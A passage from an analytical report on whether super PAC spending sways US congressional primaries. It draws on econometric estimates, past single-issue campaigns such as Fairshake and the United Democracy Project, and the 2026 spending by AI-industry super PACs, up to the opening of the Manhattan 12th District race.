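Here β measures how effective a group's money is. Cox estimates it separately for candidates, for super PACs, and for parties and traditional PACs combined. The known factors include the district's income and past votes, the candidate's position, and whether the candidate is an incumbent. Cox also adjusts spending for local advertising prices.

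The square root builds in diminishing returns, so a group must spend four times as much to double its effect. If its first $1 million has an effect of 1, its second adds 0.41 and its tenth only 0.16. But Cox chose the square root in advance rather than estimating it from the data. Cox also takes the square root of each group's spending separately, which oddly implies that a super PAC could become 41% more effective by splitting in half and running the same ads. Sides and colleagues found that the effect of television ads in general elections was nearly proportional to their volume, with returns diminishing only at very high volumes. The evidence for diminishing returns is therefore weaker than the models suggest, although returns must eventually diminish because a district has a limited number of persuadable voters.

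The selection problem arises from unobserved appeal, because an impressive candidate attracts both votes and money. Cox therefore needs an instrument, which is something that changes how much a group can spend but has no other connection to the race. The main one is the income of the group's donors in other states. If incomes fall in a Connecticut suburb where many of a super PAC's donors live, the group has less to spend in Ohio, for reasons unrelated to Ohio's candidates. Cox also uses how much those donors' political views vary, since a group with like-minded donors should find fundraising easier. This second instrument seems less convincing, because the mix of donors may depend on the kind of candidate a group supports.

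The estimates of β are below, with 95% confidence intervals. A higher figure means that the same spending wins more votes.

| Whose money | General election | Republican primary | Democratic primary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 0.045 (0.012 to 0.077) | 0.027 (0.018 to 0.037) | 0.042 (0.029 to 0.054) |
| Super PACs | 0.015 (0.005 to 0.026) | 0.021 (0.007 to 0.035) | 0.004 (−0.006 to 0.014) |
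| Parties and traditional PACs | 0.018 (−0.012 to 0.049) | 0.004 (−0.009 to 0.017) | 0.023 (−0.009 to 0.056) |

In Republican primaries, super PAC spending was about three-quarters as effective as spending by candidates, a difference well within the margin of error. In Democratic primaries it was about a tenth as effective, and Cox could not distinguish its effect from zero.

Candidates' money probably goes further than super PACs' money partly because candidates pay less for television. Stations must offer candidates their lowest rates but can charge super PACs whatever they like. *Market-Based Campaign Finance Reform* (Cox and Warshaw, 2025) puts the gap at 40% to 100%. Candidates also know their own strengths better, and their ads are less negative.

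These estimates do not establish that AI money can win Republican primaries but not Democratic ones. If the two super PAC estimates are independent, the difference between them falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Cox suggests that super PACs did well in Republican primaries partly because of organized efforts by funders such as the Koch brothers, which would reflect the work of particular groups rather than a trait of Republican voters. There was also little Democratic spending to study. In primaries with an incumbent running, super PACs spent about $9 million on Democratic candidates and $20 million on Republicans from 2010 to 2018.

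The primary estimates are also less reliable than the general-election ones. Cox calculated them without the donor instruments, which work poorly in primaries because groups have fewer donors there and often spend nothing. Using the instruments gave largely similar results, but this is weak evidence because the instruments are weak. Most of the control variables describe the district, so they are the same for every candidate in a primary and don't measure which one was stronger to begin with. The estimates are therefore too high if super PACs backed the stronger candidates, and too low if they stepped in to help candidates who were struggling.

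### Why spending on both sides largely cancels out

Cox used the model's estimates to simulate the elections from 2010 to 2018 without super PACs. In general elections with an incumbent, candidates, parties and traditional PACs spent 8.5% more to make up for the missing money, and total spending fell by only 3%. The average Republican vote share fell by 2.2%, or about one percentage point for a candidate near 50%, though the confidence interval narrowly includes zero. Republicans lost six or seven seats per election across the 325 districts analyzed.

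Cox then simulated a ban on Republican super PACs that left Democratic ones free to spend. Republicans lost a further 1.03 points, roughly doubling their loss. In a more extreme version, only the Republican candidate's own campaign could spend, and the Republican win rate rose by 14.4%. Money can therefore matter a great deal when only one side spends it, which explains why donors keep giving even though a ban on both sides would change little.

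The forecast depends heavily on these responses. When Cox removed super PACs from the model but held everyone else's behavior fixed, the predicted effect had the wrong sign in 40% of districts. The final version of the paper (Cox 2026, *Econometrica*), which uses data up to 2020, again found that spending by both sides prompts offsetting responses and has "limited net equilibrium effects."

Other evidence fits this account. *School Shootings and the Strategic Contributions of Gun Policy PACs* (Baldwin and Iwasaki, 2026) found that PACs on both sides of the gun debate gave much more after school shootings, mainly in closely contested districts, with no measurable net effect on election results. In Massachusetts's 2012 Senate race, Elizabeth Warren and Scott Brown each promised to give money to a charity of the other's choice if an outside group spent on their behalf. Outside groups accounted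 for 9% of spending in that race, compared with 47% to 64% in three other competitive Senate races that year, according to Cox and Warshaw. Few candidates have copied the pledge, because both must agree to it and one of them usually expects to benefit from outside money.

Candidates cannot always replace lost support. *Unobserved Contributions and Political Influence* (Battaglini, Leone Sciabolazza and colleagues, 2024) treats the deaths of major donors as sudden losses of outside money. After the deaths, fewer outside ads ran and the campaigns did worse, according to Cornell University's summary, *Economists uncover hidden influence of top campaign donors* (2024).

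Outside spending by opposing sides is also less likely to cancel out in primaries. In 94% of the House general elections where a super PAC spent, a party committee or traditional PAC did too. Super PACs were the only outside spenders in 43% of the primaries they entered. Cox estimates that without super PACs, Republican incumbents' vote share in contested primaries would have been 3.2% higher on average, though this interval too includes zero. For Democratic incumbents, the change was only 0.3%. Super PACs mostly helped challengers, but incumbents still rarely lost. An AI network would have the best chance of changing a nomination in an open primary where no comparable group was helping the other side.

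### Whether super PACs spend to win or to gain access

A super PAC might spend on a race even if it cannot change the result, because it expects the winner to be grateful. Kenkel and Meisels (2023), in *Competition and Free-Riding in Electoral Campaigns with Outside Spending*, tried to separate this motive from the desire to win. In their model, a group benefits when its candidate wins, and it may also want policy favors, which the winner gives out in proportion to each supporter's spending.

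The two motives should lead to different spending. A group that only wants its candidate to win can spend less when allies spend heavily, because their money helps the same candidate. Economists call this free-riding. A group that wants favors has a reason to keep spending, since otherwise its allies will get a larger share of them.

Kenkel and Meisels applied the model to 2,276 House general elections from 2004 to 2020, with spending by 15,776 committees. They set the value of victory at 1 and estimated how much each type of group valued the favors. The estimate for super PACs was zero, the same as for candidates' own campaigns, so their spending looked like that of groups that only wanted to win. But the confidence interval ran up to 0.21, so super PACs could have valued the favors up to about a fifth as much as victory.

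The result also depends on the model correctly describing what drives spending. Its highest estimate was for party committees, at 0.22, but Kenkel and Meisels think it unlikely that parties are competing for favors. Something else must be keeping the parties' spending high, and similar factors could hide a real interest in access among super PACs. Many super PACs in the data also existed to help one party win seats. An AI network that supports both parties and often spends in safe seats has different aims, so the finding may not apply to it.

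Kenkel and Meisels also estimated what would have happened without outside spending. Democrats won 44.3% of the races studied and would have been favored in 43.0% without that spending. Although the net change was small, the model's favorite differed from the actual winner in 171 races. Outside money did not necessarily decide all of them, because favorites sometimes lose for reasons unrelated to money. The estimates of spending's effectiveness were also very imprecise.

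### An extra million dollars in an open primary

No study has directly measured what an extra $1 million does in an open House primary, but Cox's results allow a rough calculation. About $438,000 in additional spending raised a general-election candidate's ratio of votes to abstentions by 21%. In an even two-way race, that would raise the candidate's vote share from 50% to nearly 55% if nobody responded to the extra spending.

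The β for super PAC money in Republican primaries was a little under half as large. Adjusting for this smaller β and scaling up to $1 million gives a gain of about 5 points in an even two-candidate Republican primary (roughly 2 to 8, based on the confidence interval for β). The same calculation for a Democratic primary gives about 1 point (−1 to 3.5). These ranges don't include the uncertainty in the 21% figure or any selection bias.

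In a median Republican primary of 64,000 votes, a 5-point gain would be 3,200 votes, at about $310 each. In a median Democratic primary of 72,000 votes, a 1-point gain would be 720 votes, at nearly $1,400 each. Either gain would be somewhat smaller in a crowded field. If two Republicans were tied at 25%, the same money would put one ahead by about 5 points, compared with 10 in a two-way race.

The calculation assumes that every dollar has the same effect. If returns diminish as Cox assumes, a group's first million dollars would achieve more than the calculation implies, and its fifth million much less. The largest AI campaigns are also far outside the range of the data. According to Cox and Warshaw, super PACs spent an average of $406,000 in the House races they entered in 2020, while Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores. Cox's figures cannot show whether the last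 few million dollars in such a race had any effect.

The result is close to the range from the field experiments, where the precision-weighted average effect in primaries was 1.2 points and the effect of Rick Perry's television ads was about 5. This agreement adds only a little confidence, because both ranges are wide and neither comes from a clean test of super PAC advertising in a contested House primary.

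The experiments and the statistical studies of general elections conflict less than they first appear to. Kalla and Broockman found an average effect near zero for contact close to the election, while Sides and colleagues found that television ads work. But at the House rate, even a 1,000-ad advantage would gain a candidate less than one point, an effect too small for a typical experiment to detect. Both sets of researchers also conclude that persuasion works better when voters know less.

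The studies differ more on timing. Hill and colleagues estimated that the effect of ads in the 2006 races had a half-life of one or two days. Sides and colleagues found that September ads influenced November results about as much as October ads did, though summer ads had no effect. Campaigns that lead in advertising in September often still lead in October, which may make the effects of the two months' ads hard to separate. Timing matters for early voting and for any group deciding when to spend, but neither study examined it in primaries.

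The gap between the parties is harder to explain. If ads work in primaries because voters can't use party labels to choose between candidates, they should work in Democratic primaries too. The only precisely measured experiment in a House primary tested mail and found a gain of 1.4 points. Cox's estimate for Democrats is uncertain enough that the true effect could be that large. The estimate also comes from a period when super PACs spent little in Democratic primaries, years before AI companies and their investors became major donors.

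## What earlier single-issue campaigns achieved in primaries

The AI networks adopted a method that other single-issue groups had already tried. Since 2022, three such groups have each spent tens of millions of dollars on congressional elections: Protect Our Future on pandemic prevention, Fairshake on cryptocurrency, and the United Democracy Project on Israel. Like Public First, Protect Our Future asked the government to prepare for a rare catastrophe. Fairshake and Leading the Future share a major donor, Andreessen Horowitz, and White notes that Josh Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, was already Fairshake's longtime adviser and spokesperson.

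### Protect Our Future and Carrick Flynn

Protect Our Future worked only in Democratic House primaries, where it tried to elect members of Congress who would support funding and policies to prevent pandemics. According to FactCheck.org's *Protect Our Future PAC* (2022), the group had raised $28 million by the end of June 2022, including $23 million from Sam Bankman-Fried. He founded the crypto exchange FTX, and a jury later convicted him of fraud.

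Nearly half of Protect Our Future's spending went into the Democratic primary for Oregon's new 6th District, which had no incumbent. The nine candidates included Carrick Flynn, a former Oxford researcher on pandemic preparedness who had never held office. ProPublica's *Protect Our Future Pac Independent Expenditures* lists $10.5 million in support of Flynn and $936,000 against Andrea Salinas, a state representative. Protect Our Future also funded $846,000 of pro-Flynn spending by Justice Unites Us, a super PAC that was supposed to support Asian Americans in politics. Willamette Week (2022) reported that Protect Our Future was publicly named as the donor only after the primary.

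Salinas won with 37.0% of the vote, and Flynn came second with 18.5%, or 13,052 votes. Willamette Week's *A Crypto Billionaire's Campaign Spending Achieved Little in Oregon* (2022) put total spending on Flynn's behalf at $14 million, or $1,217 for each of his votes counted by then, compared with $101 for Salinas.

The newspaper mostly blamed Flynn and his campaign for his loss. He did little ordinary campaigning and never tried to meet the mayor of Salem, the district's largest city. He also angered environmentalists by criticizing efforts to protect the spotted owl. Some observers also saw a backlash against the outside spending. Rivals accused the super PAC of improper contact with Flynn, which its spokesman denied to Michigan Public (2022).

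The advertising also had problems. Salinas was running an ad on abortion rights when the Supreme Court's draft decision overturning *Roe v. Wade* leaked. Protect Our Future responded with an ad about the abuse Flynn's mother suffered in a care home while pregnant. Willamette Week called the ad confusing. The group's first recorded spending against Salinas came on May 11, six days before the primary, when many people had probably already returned their ballots because Oregon votes by mail.

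But the ads may still have helped Flynn. He was almost unknown in January and finished ahead of seven other candidates, several of whom had held office. If he would have received no votes without the money, the $14 million bought 13,052 votes at about $1,070 each. The price per vote was higher if some people would have voted for him anyway. That is in line with the earlier estimates of $1,160 to $1,400 per vote in a Democratic primary. At such prices, even a record sum could not make up for a weak candidate when the winner needed more than 26,000 votes.

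Protect Our Future did much better elsewhere. ProPublica lists 17 other candidates the group supported, spending an average of about $760,000 on each, and 15 of them won their primaries or advanced to the general election. The exceptions were Adam Hollier in Michigan and Joshua Lafazan in New York.

This win rate partly reflects which candidates the group picked. Lucy McBath of Georgia and Shontel Brown of Ohio were already in Congress. The group also spent $200,000 on mail for Jesús García, a Chicago congressman with no primary opponent, which cannot have changed the nomination but may have earned some goodwill. Others it supported, such as Maxwell Frost in Florida and Valerie Foushee in North Carolina, won contested primaries for open seats, where the roughly $1 million spent on each could have mattered.

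### Fairshake against Katie Porter

Fairshake began work in 2023 with money from the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple and from Andreessen Horowitz. Like Leading the Future, it has one affiliate for each party: Protect Progress for Democrats and Defend American Jobs for Republicans.

Its first famous target was Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman running for an open Senate seat in California in 2024. Follow the Crypto's *California Senate election*, from White's tracking project, records $10,044,813 in spending against her. Porter had said little about crypto, but she was an ally of Senator Elizabeth Warren, a prominent critic of the industry. According to a New Yorker account that Lawyers, Guns & Money (2024) summarized, the race was also tactically attractive because the primary came early in the year and, in such a Democratic state, Porter's defeat would not affect the balance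 of power in the Senate.

The ads called Porter a fake and a hypocrite. One accused her of taking campaign money from big banks, drug companies and oil companies, according to CoinDesk's *Crypto Political Group Fairshake Targets California Senate Candidate Katie Porter* (2024). In the final week, Fairshake also sent online ads directly to crypto owners, who tend to be young, like Porter's supporters, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024).

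In California, the top two candidates in the primary advance regardless of party. Porter came third with about 15%, behind the Democrat Adam Schiff and the Republican Steve Garvey, who each had about 32%. Fairshake boasted that her alliance with Warren had "ended her career in Congress."

Fairshake is very unlikely to have caused Porter's defeat, because she finished more than 1.1 million votes behind Garvey. In the most favorable estimate for a statewide primary, Rick Perry's television ads cost $91 a vote. At that price, $10 million would have taken about 110,000 votes from Porter, less than a tenth of the gap. A better explanation is that Schiff wanted to face a Republican in November, so he and his allies ran ads that raised Garvey's profile among Republican voters by calling him too conservative for California.

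The Los Angeles Times' *How cryptocurrency executives helped decide the California Senate primary* (2024) quoted Dennis Kelleher, who runs a group critical of the crypto industry, as "extremely skeptical" that the ads had any impact. It also quoted a spokesman for a group that backed Porter, who thought the ads had contributed significantly, especially because they ran in the final weeks. Porter received a smaller share of the vote than polls had predicted, so the ads may well have cost her votes without changing who advanced.

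In the first six primaries Fairshake entered in 2024, only one of its candidates lost, according to Public Citizen (2024). But Mueller (2025), in *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?*, found that AIPAC, its employees or its super PAC also spent money in 61 of the 65 races Fairshake and its affiliates entered that cycle. Two people who knew of Fairshake's internal discussions suggested that it had followed AIPAC into races it expected to win. Fairshake denied this and said it chose candidates on crypto policy alone.

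The overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because AIPAC endorsed 361 candidates and any active group would often have overlapped with it. The timing is stronger evidence. Fairshake started spending against Jamaal Bowman in New York 11 days before the primary and against Cori Bush in Missouri 13 days before, in both cases a month or more after AIPAC's super PAC had started. Fairshake spent $2.1 million against Bowman and $1.4 million against Bush, and shared the credit for both defeats.

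### Fairshake in Illinois and Texas

Fairshake had less success in Illinois in March 2026. It spent about $10 million against Lieutenant Governor Juliana Stratton in the Democratic primary for an open Senate seat, and millions more with Protect Progress on her main rivals. Stratton won. A super PAC supporting her raised about $12 million, including $5 million from Governor JB Pritzker, according to IPM Newsroom's *Super PAC scorecard*.

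La Shawn Ford, a state representative who had supported bills to regulate crypto and AI, won the 7th District primary comfortably even though Fairshake spent nearly $2.5 million against him. Brown (2026), in *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois's Democratic primaries*, counted at least four other groups that opposed Ford or supported his opponents. One of them, the United Democracy Project, spent $5 million, mostly to support Chicago's treasurer, Melissa Conyears-Ervin.

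Fairshake could claim one success in the state. It spent $817,000 against Robert Peters, a state senator who lost in the 2nd District. But Peters finished a distant third, and IPM Newsroom doubted that the money had made much difference. AI groups also had mixed results in the same primaries.

Two months later, the crypto network helped defeat a sitting member. Protect Progress spent nearly $5 million on a Texas primary in which redistricting had pitted Al Green, a veteran congressman, against Christian Menefee, who had only recently joined the House. The group was by far the largest spender in the race, according to Axios, and Green lost. Menefee, whom the network favored, was also an incumbent, so Green did not have the usual advantage over a challenger.

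### Jamaal Bowman and Cori Bush

The United Democracy Project (UDP), AIPAC's super PAC, increased its independent spending from about $26 million in 2022 to $37.9 million in 2024 and about $62 million by August 2026, according to OpenSecrets figures in Michigan Public (2026). Its two best-known victories came in the 2024 Democratic primaries, against members of Congress who had sharply criticized Israel.

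In New York's 16th District, UDP spent almost $9.9 million against Jamaal Bowman and nearly $4.8 million for George Latimer, the Westchester County executive, according to FactCheck.org's *United Democracy Project* (2024). Together, these sums were about 60% of all the money spent in the race. The Intercept (2024) reported that UDP's first ads said Bowman had "his own agenda" and would not work with President Biden. Latimer won by about 17 points.

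Latimer may have been that far ahead before the ads began in mid-May. His own January poll had him leading by 10 points, according to Semafor's *A struggling Jamaal Bowman hopes to stave off a devastating loss*. A late-March survey in DMFI PAC's *Westchester County Executive George Latimer holds a 17-point lead over Bowman* had him ahead 52% to 35%. Both polls came from Bowman's opponents, who had an interest in releasing good numbers. But they support the argument in *Jamaal Bowman Didn't Lose Because of AIPAC* (Grenell, 2024) that the money mattered less than how Bowman's Jewish constituents judged his words and actions.

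The Intercept reported that AIPAC recruited Latimer to run, which may have been its most important contribution. A well-known local official is more likely to challenge an incumbent if he expects millions of dollars in support, and an estimate of the ads' effect would not include this influence.

Cori Bush's defeat in St. Louis was closer. UDP spent more than $5.2 million against her and $3.3 million for Wesley Bell, the county prosecutor. The ads attacked her vote against Biden's infrastructure bill and did not focus on Israel, according to The 19th (2024). Justice Democrats, a left-wing group, spent at least $1.8 million to defend her. Bell won 51% to 46%. He too had led early, by 22 points in a February poll cited by Conservative Daily News (2024). If that poll was accurate, Bush gained ground while UDP was advertising against her, though she might have gained more without the ads.

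Cox's model gives a rough idea of whether UDP's spending could have decided these races. In an even Democratic primary, $1 million was worth about 1 point, with a wide margin of error. If returns diminish with the square root of spending, as Cox assumes, UDP's $8.5 million in St. Louis was worth 2.9 points. Moving 2.5 points from Bell to Bush would have tied the race, so the money may have been decisive. In New York, $14.7 million was worth 3.8 points, less than half of what Bowman needed, so he would probably have lost to the same opponent without UDP's spending. If each additional million instead had the same effect as the first, UDP could have decided both races.

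The 2026 rematch between Wesley Bell and Cori Bush shows how much factors besides outside spending matter. UDP spent only $3.1 million for Bell this time, yet he led Bush 69% to 27% with about a third of the vote counted, according to Jewish Insider's *Rep. Wesley Bell easily blocks Cori Bush's comeback attempt* (2026). Bell was now the incumbent, and Bush's campaign could afford just $66,400 of broadcast ads, News From The States reported.

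UDP's money could also easily have decided a less famous race in 2024, when it spent against Bob Good, a Virginia Republican who lost by 374 votes. Switching just over half that many votes would have cost about $220,000, even at $1,160 each. But President Trump had endorsed Good's opponent, and almost any factor could have decided a race this close. In California, UDP spent $4.6 million against Dave Min, a Democratic state senator, who still advanced to the general election.

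### The attack on Tom Malinowski

In February 2026, Democrats in New Jersey's 11th District held a special primary to replace Mikie Sherrill, who had become governor. One candidate, former congressman Tom Malinowski, called himself pro-Israel but was open to placing conditions on some American aid. UDP spent $2.3 million attacking him. Its ad left out Israel and criticized his 2019 vote for a bill that funded Immigration and Customs Enforcement. JNS's *AIPAC spending against former rep it once supported* pointed out that most Democrats in Congress had also supported the bill.

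Analilia Mejia, a progressive organizer far more critical of Israel than Malinowski, won the primary. She led him 29% to 28% in nearly complete returns, according to Bloomberg Government's *New Jersey Progressive Mejia Scores Upset Democratic Primary Win* (2026). Tahesha Way, the former lieutenant governor, came third with 17%. Mejia won the seat in April and later won the primary for the next full term.

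UDP therefore defeated its target, Malinowski, but did not get the member it wanted. Before the vote, Jewish Insider's *AIPAC faces test in N.J. primary as group maintains aggressive playbook* (2026) described UDP's aim as electing Way, a more reliable ally. Afterwards, UDP's spokesman said the group had anticipated that Mejia might win and would keep opposing candidates who wanted conditions on aid. The immediate result was another critic of Israel in Congress, but punishing Malinowski may still have been useful as a warning to others, as Moment's *How a New Jersey Primary Became the Face of Future Pro-Israel Advocacy* argued.

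This is also one of the most likely cases of outside money changing a nomination. Malinowski lost by fewer than 1,000 votes, according to Jewish Standard's *AIPAC helps defeat Malinowski*. At $1,160 a vote, $2.3 million in ads would have taken nearly 2,000 votes from him. About half that many would have been enough to defeat him, even if none of those voters switched to Mejia.

UDP's mistake was to attack one candidate in a field of 11. Voters who abandon the target in a two-way race can only stay home or vote for the other candidate, but here they had several alternatives. An ad accusing Malinowski of helping Trump's deportation force may have pushed his voters toward the most progressive one. UDP ran no ads for Way that might have drawn them to her.

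AIPAC's allies faced the same risk in Illinois the following month. They spent about $7 million in the 9th District, mostly against Daniel Biss, who won. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), they eased off in the final days when it seemed that an even stronger critic of Israel might win instead.

### When the money seems to help

These cases suggest some conditions for success but cannot establish them. The groups chose where to spend, and the most dramatic results then got the most attention. Several conditions also tend to occur together. Bowman had poor polls, a strong challenger and many hostile ads against him, so we cannot tell from his defeat which mattered most. With a dozen well-known races and at least five possible conditions, many explanations would fit.

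The best-supported explanation for these results is that some candidates were already weak. Bowman and Bush both trailed in polls before the main advertising began, and Green faced another incumbent. Ford and Stratton won despite heavy opposition, which suggests that money is more effective at defeating vulnerable candidates than at weakening strong ones.

Outside spending should also be more effective in an open field of little-known candidates, and Protect Our Future's victories in open seats fit this idea. But Flynn had the same advantage and lost, because his main rival had a record in office and established allies. Money can make a newcomer familiar to voters without giving him the local relationships that take years to build.

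The case for early money is weaker. Protect Our Future was buying television ads for Flynn 13 weeks before the primary (Willamette Week, *A Super PAC Continues to Spend Big on the New Congressional Seat*, 2022), and much of their effect had probably faded by the time people voted. Early commitments may matter more for recruiting a good candidate, as with Latimer, than for persuading voters.

A well-funded reply probably helps a targeted candidate, as Pritzker's money helped Stratton, but it doesn't have to match the other side's spending. Salinas and her allies spent roughly $2.5 million against the $14 million behind Flynn, and that was evidently enough for voters to hear about her.

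Candidates can also make outside spending an issue. Biss and Mejia both campaigned against AIPAC's involvement and won, while Thomas Massie tried the same in Kentucky's 2026 Republican primary and lost after pro-Israel groups spent nearly $8 million against him. Trump also wanted Massie out, so his defeat is weak evidence about whether the tactic works. Marc Veasey, a Democratic congressman from Texas, told Axios that politicians like to believe voters care who pays for the ads, but that few are "moved by it."

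## AI super PACs in the 2026 primaries

Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million on the 2026 congressional primaries, according to Sledge's analysis of Federal Election Commission records. They spent $21.3 million of this, or 42%, supporting or opposing Alex Bores in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th District. The networks divided the other $29.4 million among dozens of candidates, few of whom got much more than $1 million.

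Other counts differ because they stop at different dates and include different groups. CNBC found $44 million by the end of June, before the primary season ended. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, reported more than $50 million by June 26, a figure from the news site Transformer, which also counts smaller groups. The gap is widest for New York. Rogelberg put spending for Bores at $19 million, whereas Sledge's total implies about $13 million, after subtracting the roughly $8 million Leading the Future spent against him. Most of the difference probably comes from groups outside the two networks, such as Chris Larsen's You Can Push Back. Sledge's figures are the best for comparing the networks because they cover the whole season and exclude the smaller groups.

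Most of the spending by AI-focused super PACs came late. By mid-April, after Texas, North Carolina and Illinois had voted, Transformer had counted only $11.7 million from all of them.

### The winning records

By early July, Leading the Future had backed 28 candidates. Twenty-five had won their primaries, two had not yet had theirs, and one, Jesse Jackson Jr. of Illinois, had lost, according to CNBC. The network had also opposed Bores, who lost. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races, and they had won all but Bores's.

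Picking favorites could explain Leading the Future's record. If each of its 26 candidates whose races were over had a 90% chance of winning without help, the chance that at least 25 of them would win would be about 25%. If each had a 95% chance, it would be about 62%.

The networks tended to back candidates who were already favored to win. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who founded the tech trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that AI super PACs support the incumbent in most cases. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade working on public policy at Facebook, described the spending to Michigan Public as "a real experiment" in whether money can sway these races. But because the networks chose which races to enter, the best available check on whether their money mattered is where each candidate stood in the race before they spent it.

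### Republican open seats

American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican super PAC, concentrated on open seats that Republicans expected to hold. Its first three candidates, Jessica Steinmann and Chris Gober in Texas and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina's redrawn 1st District, all won on March 3, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). Buckhout received about $500,000 in support. Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* reported that the network spent $1.1 million in May helping Houston Gaines and Jim Kingston win in Georgia. Guardrails Alliance, a rival super PAC that favors strict AI rules, used FEC data to put Kingston's share at $960,000.

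The table below shows five of these candidates for whom there is some evidence of how strong they were without the AI money. The Texas figures come from The Texas Tribune.

| Candidate | Seat | AI money | Position apart from the AI money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jessica Steinmann | Texas 8th | $511,000 | Had Trump's endorsement |
| Tom Sell | Texas 19th | $579,000 | Won 40% in the first round, more than twice any rival's share |
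| Jace Yarbrough | Texas 32nd | $130,000 | Became the nominee when the runner-up quit the runoff |
| Chris Gober | Texas 10th | $747,000 | Had been chief lawyer for Elon Musk's super PAC |
| Jim Kingston | Georgia 1st | $960,000 | Trump had endorsed nobody when the network announced its support |

Sell is the clearest case of a group backing a likely winner. American Mission did not spend in the first round, in which Sell finished far ahead. It then reported spending $301,000 on March 9 and $278,000 on March 11, according to the filings that Transformer lists. Sell apparently won the runoff, since CNBC counted only one defeat, but he probably would have won without the help. Yarbrough won without a runoff.

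President Trump's endorsement probably helped Steinmann more than her ads did. Candidates he endorsed won important open-seat primaries around the country, and he helped defeat two incumbents, Representative Thomas Massie and Senator Bill Cassidy, according to Roll Call's *6 takeaways halfway through primary season* (2026). By June 10 the main exception was Randy Feenstra, who lost a primary for governor. Leading the Future often backed candidates after Trump had endorsed them. When it pledged $1.5 million for Kingston, Aaron Flint in Montana and Chris McGowan in Iowa, Trump had already endorsed Flint and McGowan, Fox News reported.

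Gober's and Kingston's races are the Republican primaries where AI money most likely mattered. American Mission paid for nearly half the advertising for Gober. By Cox's estimates, $747,000 would add about 4 points in an even two-candidate Republican primary, and less in a crowded one like Gober's. That could decide a close race. On the same basis, the spending for Kingston would add about 5 points, and he entered the final weeks without the endorsement that settled many other races. But there was no good poll from before the ads in either race, so it is impossible to tell whether either candidate needed the help.

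In Texas, Public First's Republican super PAC, Defending Our Values, spent almost $480,000 on Carlos De La Cruz in the 35th District and $234,000 on Alex Mealer in the 9th before the March primary. Both went to runoffs, which they must have won if CNBC's tally is right.

Mealer is an odd choice for a network that wants to preserve state AI laws until Congress passes strong safeguards. She told The Texas Tribune that she wanted "clear, uniform regulations across the country" and looked forward to helping turn Trump's AI framework into law. Under that framework, Congress would override state laws that place "undue burdens" on AI. De La Cruz was a closer match, since he favored tighter export controls on chips and better security at AI labs.

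*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost in November, ending the Republican winning streak.

### Democratic comebacks and incumbents

In Illinois, Leading the Future's Democratic super PAC, Think Big, backed two former members of Congress seeking to return. It spent $1.14 million on Melissa Bean in the 8th District, according to Guardrails Alliance, and more than $1 million on Jesse Jackson Jr. in the 2nd. Bean won and Jackson lost. Other outside groups also helped Bean, so Think Big's spending explains at most part of her win. Spending on this scale was evidently not enough to elect a candidate whom voters did not otherwise prefer. Ads may also do less for politicians who have already served in Congress, because voters know more about them.

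Think Big otherwise spent heavily on incumbents. It spent about $276,000 supporting Val Hoyle in Oregon, according to Guardrails Alliance, and about $983,000 by early June supporting Ritchie Torres in the Bronx, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Both won. Spending on incumbents may earn goodwill, but it changes a nomination only if the incumbent was at real risk of losing.

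In North Carolina's 4th District, Public First's Democratic super PAC, Jobs and Democracy, spent about $1.6 million supporting the incumbent, Representative Valerie Foushee. She led by a little more than 1,000 votes on election night, close enough for a recount, and kept her nomination. The primary field experiments imply a price of $1,160 a vote, so $1.6 million would have won her nearly 1,400 votes, more than her lead. If those votes came from her main rival, each would have widened her lead by two, and even half as many would have been enough to account for it.

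AI money is therefore more likely to have decided Foushee's race than any other 2026 nomination. But super PAC money could have close to zero effect in Democratic primaries, and in a race this tight almost anything else could have made the difference. Foushee was already in Congress, so if the money did matter, it prevented a change in membership.

Colin Allred, the other notable Democrat Public First backed, beat the incumbent, Representative Julie Johnson, in a May runoff in Dallas. Jobs and Democracy spent less than $150,000 to help him, which was too little to move many votes. Allred also had many of the advantages of an incumbent, because he had represented Dallas in the House before Johnson. But he favored a federal AI framework that would leave state laws alone, which is what the network wanted.

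### Ads that leave out AI

The ads in these races gave voters little indication that AI was at stake. American Mission's ad for Gober called him a "Trump conservative" and a "MAGA warrior." Its closest reference to AI was praise for his support for technology investment in Texas to "defeat China." The group's ad for Steinmann promised that she would "promote and advance American innovation," support the police and make life more affordable. The Texas Tribune found that most ads from AI super PACs do not explicitly mention AI. Americans for Financial Reform, a group that campaigns for tighter regulation of finance, found the same pattern among the major AI groups and noted that crypto super PACs had taken the same approach.

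Polls help explain why. In an NBC News survey in March, 57% of voters thought the risks of AI outweighed its benefits. Rogelberg reported that Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, found AI had gained importance faster than any other issue but still ranked only 29th out of 39. An industry group that praised AI in its ads would be promoting something unpopular, while a safety group that warned about AI would be using its airtime on an issue that most voters rank well below others. Both groups do better with ads about issues that primary voters already care about.

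Voters therefore did not endorse light regulation of AI by choosing Steinmann, or strict regulation by choosing Foushee. The candidates' positions were often public, but voters had to look for them. Steinmann's website, for example, had sections on AI and cryptocurrency. Brian Roberts, a professor of government at the University of Texas at Austin, told the Tribune that the groups aimed to "elect kindred spirits" who already agreed with them. They can do that without arguing about AI in public.

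### The race for New York's 12th District

The exception was Manhattan's 12th District, which runs from 14th Street to the top of Central Park and has the highest income per person of any district in the country, according to WYSU (2026). It is safely Democratic, and Jerry Nadler's retirement left it open for the June 23 primary.

Bores, a 35-year-old state assemblyman from the Upper East Side, entered the race in October 2025. He had led the effort to pass the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law, and promised to pursue similar rules in Congress. His main rival was Micah Lasher, an assemblyman from the Upper West Side who had worked for Governor Kathy Hochul. Hochul, Nadler and former mayor Michael Bloomberg supported Lasher. He had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he supported a moratorium on building data centers, as Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* pointed out.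 Bores could not name a policy disagreement with Lasher when an interviewer asked for one.

The other well-known candidates were Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy with a large following on social media, and George Conway, a former Republican lawyer who wanted to impeach Trump.

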